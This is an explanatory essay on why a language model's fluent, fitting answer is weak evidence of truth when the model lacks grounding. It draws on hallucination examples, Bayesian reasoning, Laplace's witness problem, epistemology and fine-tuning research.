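# Whether a language model's plausible answer is evidence of truth when the model knows nothing of the subject

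## What do plausible, true and grounded mean for a model's answer?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text and then writes its own, usually in reply to a question. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. Their answers are mostly correct on well-documented subjects, but on subjects the training text barely covers, they can be false even when they are just as fluent and fit the question just as well. A reader with no other source then has to decide whether that fit is any reason to believe the answer.

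On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, apparently without web search (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT said the letters can mean different things and offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that it is a closed-end fund traded in New York. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong, and none of the chatbots declined to answer or asked for context.

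PGGB does have real meanings. The Production Guild of Great Britain, a membership body for people who work in film and television production, uses the abbreviation. In genomics, *Building pangenome graphs* (Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues, 2024) describes software called the PanGenome Graph Builder, also abbreviated PGGB. But someone who had heard of neither would have had little reason to object to the three inventions. The initials of Claude's invention are P, H, G, G, I, F, which don't match PGGB, but this is easy to miss when the fund and the stock exchange sound right.

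People routinely infer that an answer is true because it fits the question. This often works when the answer comes from another person, because a colleague who replies "Production Guild of Great Britain" has probably come across the guild. Whether it works for a language model depends on how the model arrives at its answers.

### How a model produces an answer

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that developers train language models on data instead of programming them directly, and that whatever a model has learned is encoded in the billions of computations it performs for every word it writes. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. It takes weeks or months and exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Throughout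 pretraining, a language model's task is to predict the next word from the text so far. When the prediction is poor, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network to make the actual next word more probable.

After pretraining, the model can take any beginning and assign a probability to each word that might follow. The software picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, which Kalai and colleagues write in this way (the bar means "given"):

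p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

In practice the units are tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words, but nothing here depends on that.

Suppose the text so far is a person's name followed by "was born on". To use invented numbers, if the model gives "September" a probability of 1/12 and then gives "10" a probability of 1/30, the date "September 10" has a probability of 1/360. No step of this calculation checks a register of births. If the training text repeated this person's birthday hundreds of times, the right month and day will get nearly all of the probability. If the birthday never appeared in the training text, the probability spreads out over the calendar, and the software still picks something that looks like a date, because the training text contained many dates.

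Pretraining text has no labels marking statements as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) points out. A diagram in the article describes next-word prediction as "Optimizes plausibility, not correctness". That is a fair description of the objective, but predicting text well can still require getting facts right. Texts that mention the capital of France mostly say Paris, so a model must get the capital right to predict them well. Plausibility and correctness diverge when few or no texts state the fact.

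Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a usable assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples and reward outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that pass a check. This reduces false answers but does not eliminate them, partly because common tests give credit for lucky guesses and none for admitting ignorance. Finally, the company builds the model into a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model (GPT-5, say) from the system around it (ChatGPT), which may add a search engine. In PGGB's case, a system that searched the web could have found the guild's own site, regardless of what its model had learned.

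### Three things that "plausible" can mean

One way for an answer to be plausible is to be the right type of thing. A "when" question needs a date, a "who" question a person, and an unknown abbreviation a string of words with suitable initials. Language models now almost always meet this standard, but older models were less reliable. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from only the previous two. Kalai and colleagues give the example "She lost it and was completely out of…". A trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it cannot choose between "her mind" and "his mind". The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that the errors of such older models were easier to detect because the output was often nonsense. Checking an answer's grammar and type now filters out far fewer bad answers than it used to.

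A second meaning is that the model itself assigns the answer a high probability, which most readers never see. Researchers sometimes use this probability as a proxy for how likely an event is in the world. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) separates the two, treating plausibility as a matter of degree that depends on context and follows what happens in the world rather than what appears in text. The proxy can fail badly. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) compared sentences about possible and impossible events and found that language models do not reliably tell them apart. The models did worse when the word that made an event impossible was common or closely related to the rest of the sentence, so familiar wording can raise the probability of a sentence that could not be true.

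An answer may also be plausible to a particular reader because it agrees with what that reader already believes. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. Murakami is a famous novelist and is often predicted to win, so many readers will find the answer plausible, but the winner was Jon Fosse. Someone who had never heard of Fosse might find the true answer less convincing.

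An answer can often fit one of these meanings without fitting another. Any single date for a stranger's birthday is the right type of answer, but a model that has learned nothing about the stranger should assign it a low probability. The Murakami answer is the right type and agrees with expectations, but it is false. For some questions, every answer of the expected type is false. Liu and colleagues ask for the capital of Freedonia, a country that exists only in a Marx Brothers film. The expected answer is a city, but the correct reply is that there is no such country.

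Readers are tempted to infer "it is true" from "it fits" mostly because of the first meaning, and a little because of the third. An answer fits when it has the right kind, form and tone for the question and nothing in it looks wrong to the reader. Fit therefore depends partly on the reader. A genomics researcher, for example, would have rejected "Perfect Guard Group Buy" at once.

### Grounding, and how much of it there can be

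An answer is true if it matches the facts. It is grounded if it comes from information that the model has learned or been given, and that information depends on the facts about the subject. A myth that a thousand websites copy from one another may strongly influence a model, but it does not ground the model's answer, because the websites would repeat it whatever the facts were.

Grounding comes in degrees. An answer is best grounded when the fact itself appeared many times in the training text, as Einstein's birthday and the capitals of countries did. A date that appeared only once, in an obituary, gave the model much less to learn from.

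Sometimes the training text covered the subject but not the fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the same work, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three wrong titles, among them "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" and "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games". All three titles belong to machine learning, which is Kalai's field, so the models had probably learned enough about him to get the field right but not the title. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, a press account of research inside Anthropic's models, describes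 a mechanism that would produce such errors. The model recognises a name, which switches off its default of not answering, even though it lacks the specific fact.

*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that is harder to classify. A model named Queen Urraca of Castile as the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal. His mother was Dulce of Barcelona, and Urraca was his wife. The answer seems to reflect a real association between Urraca and Afonso but gets the relationship wrong, which might make it more convincing to a reader who half remembers some Portuguese history.

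A model has less to draw on when its training text contained nothing about the subject but plenty about similar ones. For example, the text may never have mentioned a particular Welsh village, but the model may still have learned what Welsh villages tend to be like. An answer based on such patterns is an educated guess, and it can do better than chance. The model has even less to draw on when it has learned nothing similar either, as when a model that has learned no Māori receives a question in Māori. If the subject does not exist, there are no facts about it for training text to contain, though a text may say that it is fictional.

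An answer is ungrounded if the model produces it without information that depends on the facts about the subject, whether or not the answer is true. It is often impossible to tell from outside how much grounding an answer had. For example, the three models may have been trained on text containing the abbreviation PGGB, since the genomics paper was in print a year before the test and *A pangenome graph reference of 30 chicken genomes* also spells it out. We don't know whether any of the models trained on these texts. The meaning of PGGB may have been missing from their training data, or it may have appeared too rarely for them to reproduce it.

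Grounding can come from retrieved documents as well as from training. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches a document while answering and adds its text to the model's input. The model then has information about the subject even if its training supplied none. Liu and colleagues accept that this substantially reduces false answers to factual questions, but a model can still misinterpret the text or rely on what it learned before. In their Freedonia example, the retrieved document states that the country is fictional and has no capital, but the model's answer gives the capital as "Freedstadt", on the east coast, and the population as two million.

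### What counts as a hallucination

People usually call answers like "Freedstadt" hallucinations, but the meaning of the word has changed. Liu and colleagues trace it to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original text. In work on automatic summaries, it came to mean anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. It later came to mean mainly a false statement about the world, as people began asking models open questions without giving them a document.

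Both meanings, the older one about grounding and the newer one about truth, are still in use. OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", while the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues mentions a common alternative definition, any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Zhang and colleagues also count statements that nobody can verify as hallucinations, but concede that others object. Some researchers use a narrower term, confabulation, for answers a model gives without sufficient knowledge. According to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, such answers typically change from one attempt to the next, as they did for Kalai's birthday.

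OpenAI's definition is more useful for judging an answer's truth, with the addition that the false statement usually comes without any sign of doubt. Grounding is a separate matter under this definition, so a model that correctly guesses a birthday has not hallucinated, but its answer is still ungrounded. A model can also give a false answer when it has the correct information. Liu and colleagues describe a model that summarises an article about a company whose revenue fell short of expectations, and writes that the company exceeded them.

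### Evidence, and a birthday with 365 answers

Evidence is an observation that changes the probability of a claim because it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, or the reverse. For example, an entry in a register of births is strong evidence of a birthday. Registrars make mistakes, but an entry reading "10 September" is far more likely for someone whose birthday is 10 September than for anyone else. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely it is. An observation that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false is not evidence, however reassuring it may feel.

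A model asked for the birthday of an obscure person, whose birthday appears nowhere in its training text, might answer "10 September". That answer is plausible, but so is every other date. Leaving out 29 February, there are 365 possible dates, and only one is true. If birthdays are equally common on all of them, the chance that such a guess is right is 1 in 365, which is the figure OpenAI gives. Checking plausibility would let a reader reject "40 September", but it can't help the reader choose among real dates.

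The birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones of the same form, so the model's "10 September" has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, the same as a date picked at random. The chance is harder to calculate for PGGB, because nobody can list all the phrases that would suit those four letters, and more than one of them is correct.

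## When does the fit of an answer make it more likely to be true?

When a model gives a stranger's birthday, it is clearly guessing, and any real date would fit. In most cases, though, the reader doesn't know whether the model is guessing, some false answers look wrong, and occasionally a true one does too. The reader can then use probability theory to work out how much an answer's fit should count as evidence that it is true.

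### Fit and misfit in Bayes' rule

Bayes' theorem is a formula for conditional probabilities, which are probabilities of one thing given another. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. A new observation changes the odds by simple multiplication:

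odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for an answer that fits is P(fits | true) / P(fits | false). Suppose 99% of true answers fit, and 95% of the model's false answers do too. These numbers are invented but reasonable for a model that writes fluently. The ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so seeing that an answer fits raises its chance of being true from 50% to 51%. It would take 17 independent observations of this strength to double the odds.

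A misfit changes the odds much more than a fit does. Only 1% of true answers fail to fit, against 5% of false ones, so the odds that the answer is true fall to a fifth of what they were (0.01/0.05). The answer that started with a 50% chance of being true drops to 17%.

This asymmetry does not depend on the exact numbers. At most 100% of true answers can fit, so the likelihood ratio for fit can never exceed 1 / P(fits | false). If 95% of false answers fit, that limit is about 1.05. The ratio for a misfit has no such limit. If true answers never misfit, one misfit proves the answer false, as with "40 September".

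The ceiling depends on how fluent the false answers are. If an older program's false answers fitted only 20% of the time, fit would multiply the odds by about five. As models have become better at writing, fit has therefore lost most of its value as evidence, and it would have done so even if their true answers had not changed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* gives the theorem's central insight as the principle that a hypothesis is confirmed by any data "that its truth renders probable". A true answer very probably fits, but its fit is weak evidence because the answer would probably fit even if it were false. The encyclopedia's *Inductive Logic* puts more weight on a hypothesis's competitors, explaining that evidence supports the hypothesis by undermining them. An answer's fit does little to undermine its competitors, because most of them fit too.

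### Why fit seems to count for more

Fit can be weak evidence of truth, even though an answer that is a date has passed a test that most strings of characters would fail. How much passing the test supports the answer depends on where the answer came from.

Suppose we write birthdays as four digits, with the day before the month, so that 10 September is 1009. There are 10,000 strings of four digits, and 365 of them are dates (leaving out 29 February). A machine that picks four digits at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a particular stranger's birthday. If the digits turn out to form a date, the chance rises to 1 in 365, which is about 27 times as high. More generally, if N candidates fit the question and one of them is true, a random string that fits has a 1 in N chance of being the true one.

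A fluent model with no information about the stranger always gives a real date. Its chance of being right is 1 in 365 both before and after the reader checks that the answer is a date, because the model's answer was already limited to the 365 possible dates. A reader who knows that the answer came from a fluent model has already taken this into account, so treating the fit as a further reason to believe the answer would count it twice.

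The right comparison for a chatbot's answer is with the other things a fluent model might have written, and in that comparison the answer's fit is no evidence that it is true. Fit is strong evidence when the alternative is a random string.

A fitting answer is better evidence of knowledge when it comes from a person than from a language model, because people who don't know something often show it. A colleague who has never heard of PGGB will usually say so. If a colleague is equally likely to know the answer or not, and would give a fitting reply 99% of the time when they know and 20% of the time when they don't, a fitting reply raises the chance that they know from 50% to 83%. For a model whose ungrounded answers fit 95% of the time, the same calculation gives 51%.

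### The chance that the model is grounded

If fit can't tell the reader whether the model had information about the subject, the reader has to estimate this some other way. Let g be the probability that the answer is grounded, r the probability that a grounded answer is right, and c the probability that an ungrounded one is right. An answer can be true because the model was grounded and got it right, which has probability g × r. It can also be true because the model was ungrounded and its guess was correct, which has probability (1 − g) × c. No answer can be both, so the two probabilities add up:

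P(true) = g·r + (1 − g)·c

The value of r is below 1 because models sometimes misreport information they have, as in the summary that turned a company's disappointing revenue into a success. The value of c depends on the question. It is 1/365 for a stranger's birthday, and much higher for some questions where typical answers are often right. With r = 0.95 and c = 0.02, the formula gives these results:

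| Chance that the model is grounded (g) | Grounded and right | Ungrounded and right | Chance that the answer is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.002 | 85.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.010 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.018 | 11.3% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 2.0% |

An answer about a famous physicist might belong in the top row and an answer about an obscure botanist in the third. Both might give a single date in a confident sentence, but the first has an 86% chance of being true and the second an 11% chance. With these values of r and c, an answer is more likely true than false only if g is above about 52%.

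When g is 0, only c is left. The answer is then as likely to be true as a guess of that kind usually is, which depends on the base rate, meaning how common the guessed answer is among similar cases. Suppose that nine in ten villages in some region have a church. A model that knows nothing about one of these villages but says it has a church will be right 90% of the time. A reader would be justified in believing it, but only because churches are common there, and could have reached the same conclusion without asking the model.

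The formula simplifies grounding by treating it as all or nothing. The chatbots that invented titles for Kalai's dissertation had apparently learned Kalai's field but not the title. Such cases would need a separate term, with an accuracy between c and r. Also, g has to be the share of grounded answers among those the model gives. This share is higher if the model tends to decline when it has no information.

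### Laplace's witness

A stranger's birthday has 365 possible values, and a dissertation could have any of countless titles. Having more possible alternatives does not always make an answer less credible, as the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed with the example of a witness to a lottery.

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace imagines an urn with 1,000 numbered tickets. Someone draws one, and a witness announces that it is number 79. Experience has shown that this witness tells the truth nine times in ten. The announcement could have come about in two ways:

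- Number 79 came out and the witness told the truth. The probability is 1/1,000 × 9/10, or 9/10,000.
- Another number came out (999/1,000), the witness lied (1/10) and happened to choose 79 from the 999 numbers still in the urn (1/999). The probability is 1/10,000.

The true report is nine times as probable as the false one, so the chance that 79 came out is 9/10, the same as the witness's reliability. With a million tickets, number 79 would be a thousand times less likely to come out, but a lying witness would also be a thousand times less likely to pick it, so the chance would still be 9/10.

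Laplace's mathematical version, in *On the Probability of Testimonies*, also allows for honest mistakes, which is closer to a language model's situation. If the witness never lies but is sometimes mistaken, and the mistakes fall equally on all the other tickets, belief in the report should likewise equal the probability that the witness is not mistaken.

If a model gets 95% of a certain group of birthdays right and its errors are spread evenly over the other dates, its answer "10 September" warrants 95% confidence, even though any particular date started with a probability of 1 in 365. The model outputs "10 September" with probability 0.95 if that is the birthday and 0.05/364 if the birthday is some other date, so the likelihood ratio is nearly 7,000.

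This is consistent with the ratio of 1.04 for fit because the two concern different evidence. Fit is only the fact that the model named a date, while the evidence here is which date it named. A grounded model's choice of date depends on the person's real birthday. An ungrounded model is equally likely to say "10 September" whatever the real birthday is, so its choice of date has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence.

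Between these extremes, a report can be evidence for a claim that is still probably false. Laplace points out that with three tickets in the urn, a report makes the named ticket more probable if the witness is right more than a third of the time. With n tickets, the threshold is 1/n. A model that gets 5% of obscure birthdays right does 18 times better than chance, so its answer is evidence for the date it names, even though 19 out of 20 such answers are wrong.

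#### When errors are not spread evenly

Laplace's result depends on the errors being spread evenly, and the *Essay* shows how it fails when they aren't. Suppose the witness has placed a large bet on 79 and would, when lying, name it one time in nine. The probability of a false report of 79 is now 999/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/9, or 111/10,000. The chance that 79 was drawn falls from 90% to 9/120, or 7.5%.

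A language model can give some wrong answers more often than others. If a model that hasn't learned who won a literary prize tends to name Haruki Murakami, then "Murakami" is less likely to be right than the model's overall record on prizes suggests. A name that the model rarely produces by default is more likely to be right than that record suggests. The answer that best fits a reader's expectations may therefore be among the less trustworthy. Laplace also warns that a lottery ticket is more easily mistaken for one that resembles it. The model that gave Afonso II's wife as his mother made this kind of mistake. Laplace admits that it would be very difficult to put all such considerations into a formula.

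Errors are most concentrated when only one false answer is possible. Laplace replaces the numbered tickets with 999 black balls and one white ball. The same witness, truthful nine times in ten, says the white ball was drawn. A true report of white still has probability 9/10,000. But if a black ball was drawn and the witness lies, he can only say "white", so a false report of white has probability 999/1,000 × 1/10, or 999/10,000. The chance that the ball is white is therefore 9/1,008, less than 1%.

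Yes-or-no questions about rare properties work like this. Suppose that a meteorite has hit one village in 1,000, and that a model answers correctly for 90% of the villages that were hit and 90% of those that were not. When it says that a particular village was hit, it is right less than 1% of the time. A model with the same 90% accuracy on birthdays would deserve 90% belief in any date it gave. The reader therefore needs to know how often the model is right, and also how its errors are distributed over the possible answers. (Several witnesses who agree require another calculation, in which much depends on whether they could have heard one another.)

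### Which track record counts

The discussion so far assumes a model's reliability is known. In practice, someone has to measure it on a set of questions, and the result depends on which questions they choose.

Suppose a model answers 960 questions about well-documented subjects and gets 948 right, then answers 40 questions about the birthdays of obscure people and gets 2 right. Overall it is right on 950 of 1,000 questions, or 95%, but it is right on only 5% of the birthdays. A reader who relies on the overall figure when asking for an obscure botanist's birthday will be far too confident in the answer.

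The obvious remedy is to use a narrower class of questions, but it is hard to know how narrow to make it. The question about the botanist belongs with questions about birthdays, scientists, people who died before 1900 and people whom few websites mention. Each class may have a different success rate, and none is the official one. Narrowing the class further soon leaves too few questions to measure anything. The narrowest class contains only the question itself, so the model's success rate on it is either 0% or 100%, and the reader can't tell which without already knowing whether the answer is true.

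Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish estimating one individual probability from making many such predictions at once. They argue that statistical tools can efficiently minimise the problem across many predictions but cannot solve it for a single case. A company that grades a million of its model's answers can find out which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. A reader with one answer about one botanist can use those results, but must still decide which of them apply.

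A similar difficulty affects process reliabilism, a well-known theory of knowledge that says a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), perception and good reasoning are typical reliable processes, while guesswork and wishful thinking are unreliable. The theory could help a reader decide whether to believe a chatbot, but only if the reader can identify the process that matters.

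In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) give the example of Smith, who looks out of the window, sees a maple tree and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. The particular events in Smith's eyes and brain happen only once, and only a type of process can have a success rate. These events belong to endlessly many types. One is forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. Another is recognising a maple by its leaves, which is more reliable. A third is identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable, although the obstruction here is a transparent window. A reliabilist has to say which type determines whether Smith's belief is justified.

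Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a general principle instead of choosing a convenient type case by case. It must give sensible verdicts. And it must describe the process without judging whether the evidence was good, since reliability was supposed to explain that. They consider types from common sense, types from science and types that vary with context, and find that none works. One of their examples, "a quick glance", is too broad because a glance is enough to learn that there is a tree in the back yard but not how many leaves it has. "Asking a chatbot" is too broad in the same way, since it covers questions about both Einstein's birthday and a stranger's.

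Philosophers have not settled whether any published response to the generality problem is satisfactory, according to the overview on PhilArchive, an archive of philosophy papers. Michael Bishop has argued that every theory of justification needs a solution, not just reliabilism. Conee disputes this in *The specificity of the generality problem* (2013).

A reader can estimate a rough probability without a full theory of justification. A good class does not mix questions with very different success rates, and the mixture formula can help decide where to divide them. If r is 0.95 and c is 0.02, whether the model was grounded matters far more than whether the botanist was Welsh. But the reader cannot see grounding directly and has to estimate g from a class of similar questions, such as questions about people whom few websites mention, so the choice of class affects that estimate too.

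### The best explanation of a fitting answer

Few readers make calculations like these. They are more likely to wonder why Claude would describe a closed-end fund traded in New York if no such fund existed. A reader who concludes that the fund exists is making an inference to the best explanation, also called abduction, which means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), several philosophers think our trust in what other people tell us rests on such inferences. Jonathan Adler, for example, argues that the best explanation for an assertion is normally that the speaker believes it for responsible reasons and wants the listener to believe it too.

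*Inference to the Best Explanation* (Lipton, 2000) distinguishes two senses of "best". The likeliest explanation is the most probable one, while the loveliest is the one that would provide the most understanding if it were correct. Saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely to be correct, but it explains almost nothing. Lipton argues that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. They favour explanations that are precise, cover many phenomena or describe a mechanism, and these also tend to be the ones they judge most probable.

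A fitting answer can be lovely in a similar way. "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" accounts for all four letters and sounds like a real technical term. This would show that the expansion is likely only if true expansions were lovelier than false ones, but a fluent model's inventions are lovely too. Lipton acknowledges the general worry when he asks why we should suppose that "ours is the loveliest of all possible worlds".

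Lipton's account of contrasts offers a better test. To explain something well, we often have to say why it happened rather than something else, and we must cite something that made the difference. In the nineteenth century, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis wanted to know why childbed fever was common in one maternity ward of a hospital but not in the other. Overcrowding or poor diet could explain the fever only if it differed between the wards. The difference was that medical students came to the ward with more fever straight from performing autopsies.

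The same test applies to a birthday. If a model is grounded, it said "10 September" rather than "11 September" because the person was born on 10 September. If it is ungrounded, the real birthday had no effect on its answer. The fluency of the answer doesn't show whether the model is grounded, because the model would have written the same sentence with another date.

The chapter *Inference to the Best Explanation* in John Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* reaches a similar conclusion about science. In the scientific cases it examines, support for the favoured explanation came from its competitors' weaknesses, not from any special virtue of its own. A hypothesis that fits the evidence strikingly well "just feels right", but Norton thinks this feeling is what makes the argument appealing, not a reason to accept it.

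#### The best of a bad lot

In *Laws and Symmetry*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen made an influential objection to inference to the best explanation. People can compare only the hypotheses that someone has thought of, so the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". The best hypothesis in a set can be no more probable than the claim that the set contains the truth, so believing that it is probably true requires a prior belief that the truth is probably in the set.

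The three expansions of PGGB form a bad lot because neither of the real meanings is among them. A reader who asked all three chatbots, compared their answers carefully and chose the most convincing one would still end up with a false answer.

Van Fraassen considers three defenses of the inference. One is privilege, the claim that we are naturally disposed to think of the right range of hypotheses. He argues that evolution does not establish this, because natural selection rewarded past success and cannot guarantee success with new theories. We can test the claim of privilege for a language model, and it is most plausible for facts that the training text stated often.

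Another defence is that we sometimes have to choose. Van Fraassen accepts this for action but not for belief. If a princess must open one of N doors, with tigers behind all but one, her choice shows only that she thought her door had at least a 1 in N chance of being safe. Likewise, someone who must enter a birthday on a form may have to use the model's date, but having to use it is no reason to believe it.

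The remaining, more modest defence treats explanatory power as a sign of truth that should raise a hypothesis's probability without proving it. Van Fraassen replies that many theories, most of them not yet formulated, would explain the evidence at least as well as our best one. Most of these must be false, he argues, because they contradict one another. If all we know about our best theory is that it belongs to this class, we should treat it as a random member and conclude that it is probably false. Van Fraassen himself thinks something is wrong with this argument, but maintains that it works against inference to the best explanation on its own terms.

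The argument is open to dispute in science, because scientists may know more about a theory than the fact that it explains the evidence. But it is correct when a model gives a birthday with no information about the real date, because the reader knows nothing that favours the model's date over the other 364.

Van Fraassen also argues that nobody should give a hypothesis more probability than Bayes' theorem does because it explains the evidence well. In his example, Peter tosses a die that may have any of ten degrees of bias towards the ace. After four aces, Bayes' theorem gives a fifth ace a probability of 0.87. A preacher persuades Peter to raise this to 0.9, because a strong bias would explain the run so well. A friend then sells Peter three bets for a total of $1,371.72, a fair price by Peter's probabilities before the first toss. If the first four tosses are all aces, the friend buys one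 of the bets back at a price that is fair by Peter's new probability. Peter receives $1,300 whether or not the four aces come up, so he is certain to lose $71.72.

A reader who has already multiplied the odds of a chatbot's answer by 1.04 for fit should therefore not raise them again because the answer is satisfying. Some philosophers doubt that a sure loss in bets is a decisive objection to such a bonus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports work by Igor Douven and others in which rules that reward good explanations reached a high probability for the true hypothesis faster than Bayes' rule did. That speed could outweigh the risk of losing money. But such rules don't help with a bad lot, in which the true hypothesis is not among the candidates.

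#### Replies to the objection

In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén divides the many replies to the objection into revisionary ones, which accept that the rule of inference needs reformulating, and reactionary ones, which hold that the objection itself is fallacious, incoherent or misguided. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) defend the objection in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, arguing that even if the best explanation of all is generally true, we need an additional premise to conclude that the best one we have come up with is true.

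One revision is to add "none of these" to the list of candidates, which guarantees that the list contains the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "none of these" makes no definite predictions, so it is hard to say how well it explains anything. It is still useful when the question is what PGGB stands for, because a reader who knows that models invent expansions can give "none of these" a high probability without knowing the correct expansion.

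Lipton and Alan Musgrave instead require the best explanation to be good enough in itself, not just better than its rivals. This would let a scientist reject a whole set of poor theories. It helps someone reading a chatbot's answers less if "good enough" means that they fit, because nearly all of them do. Theo Kuipers proposes a weaker conclusion, that the best hypothesis is closer to the truth than the others on the list. That avoids the objection, but knowing that 3 July is closer to someone's birthday than 1 January is little help to a reader who wants the actual date.

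Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, argues that the objection defeats only poorly formulated versions of the inference. In Davey's version, a person may infer the best explanation only after forming certain justified beliefs about the set of all easily available explanations, which usually happens fairly late in an inquiry. For a chatbot's answer, one easily available explanation is that the model would have written something equally fitting without any information about the subject. Someone who has never heard how language models work may not think of this explanation, and may conclude that the model must know. Once they consider it, the fit of the answer gives them almost no reason to think the model knows rather than guesses.

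## Why do models give fitting answers about things they have never met?

A model can give a fitting answer even when it hasn't learned the relevant facts, because it learns the form of answers and the facts in them from different texts. It can learn how to state a birthday from any biography, obituary or encyclopedia entry, but it can learn a particular person's birthday only from texts about that person. The training data may therefore include millions of sentences that state birthdays without including that person's.

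### Why form outlasts content

OpenAI illustrates the difference with photographs of pets. An algorithm trained on millions of photos labeled "cat" or "dog" can learn to label new ones reliably. If the labels are the pets' birthdays instead, even the most advanced algorithm will keep making mistakes, because birthdays are essentially random. Similarly, errors in spelling and matching parentheses disappear as language models grow, because both follow consistent patterns, but a larger model still can't work out a rarely mentioned birthday from other people's birthdays.

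The type of an answer also follows a consistent pattern, since "was born on" comes before a date whoever the sentence is about. The tone is consistent too, because people who don't know a date usually leave it out rather than say so. Most sentences about birthdays therefore state a date, and a model that predicts such sentences well will sound sure. Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would not be enough to prevent this. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining creates pressure towards false statements about rare facts even if the text has no errors and often contains "I don't know".

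### One ungrounded answer, step by step

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In one test, they gave the model the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, so that it would continue the text. The model answered "Pickleball" and explained that this is a paddle sport with elements of tennis, badminton and table tennis.

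After the words "plays the sport of", the model gives nearly all the probability to names of sports. The name Michael Batkin might make cricket a little more likely than sumo, but it doesn't indicate which sport he plays. As with an unknown birthday, the software still picks one of many candidates, in this case pickleball.

Once "pickleball" is in the text, the model predicts the next words as it would after any other mention of the game. Many texts describe pickleball, so the model describes the game accurately. The finished sentence contains one guess, followed by a dozen words of accurate information. A reader who looks up pickleball will find the description correct, but it would be correct even if Batkin were a swimmer.

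Lindsey and colleagues call this behaviour reasonable, because a sentence that began this way in the training text would probably go on to name a sport. When they asked the same model the question in the chat format, it apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name, because post-training had changed how it responds to unfamiliar names.

### The default answer

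As part of post-training, developers fine-tune the model, training it further on chosen questions and answers. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning also teaches a model what to do when it doesn't know the answer.

If a fine-tuning question concerns something familiar, the pretrained model already has useful associations between the question and its answer, and training can build on them. If the subject is unfamiliar, there is little to build on. The model can still reduce its errors by learning what the answers to unfamiliar questions tend to be like. The best single response to all of them is

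P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, sᵢ is the target answer or reward for example i, and L measures how badly P does on that example. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" because it does not depend on the question. They predicted that a fine-tuned model's answers would move towards this guess as questions became less familiar.

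They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a set of short-answer trivia questions. To measure how unfamiliar a trivia question was, they sampled 12 answers from the pretrained model and counted the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned several copies of the model that differed only in how they treated unfamiliar examples.

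One copy of the model was fine-tuned on exam questions whose correct letters were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. Another was fine-tuned on a set in which the correct letter of every unfamiliar example was B or C. Both copies favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second towards half B and half C, even when the correct answer was A or D. The second copy's guesses came from its fine-tuning examples and had almost nothing to do with the question.

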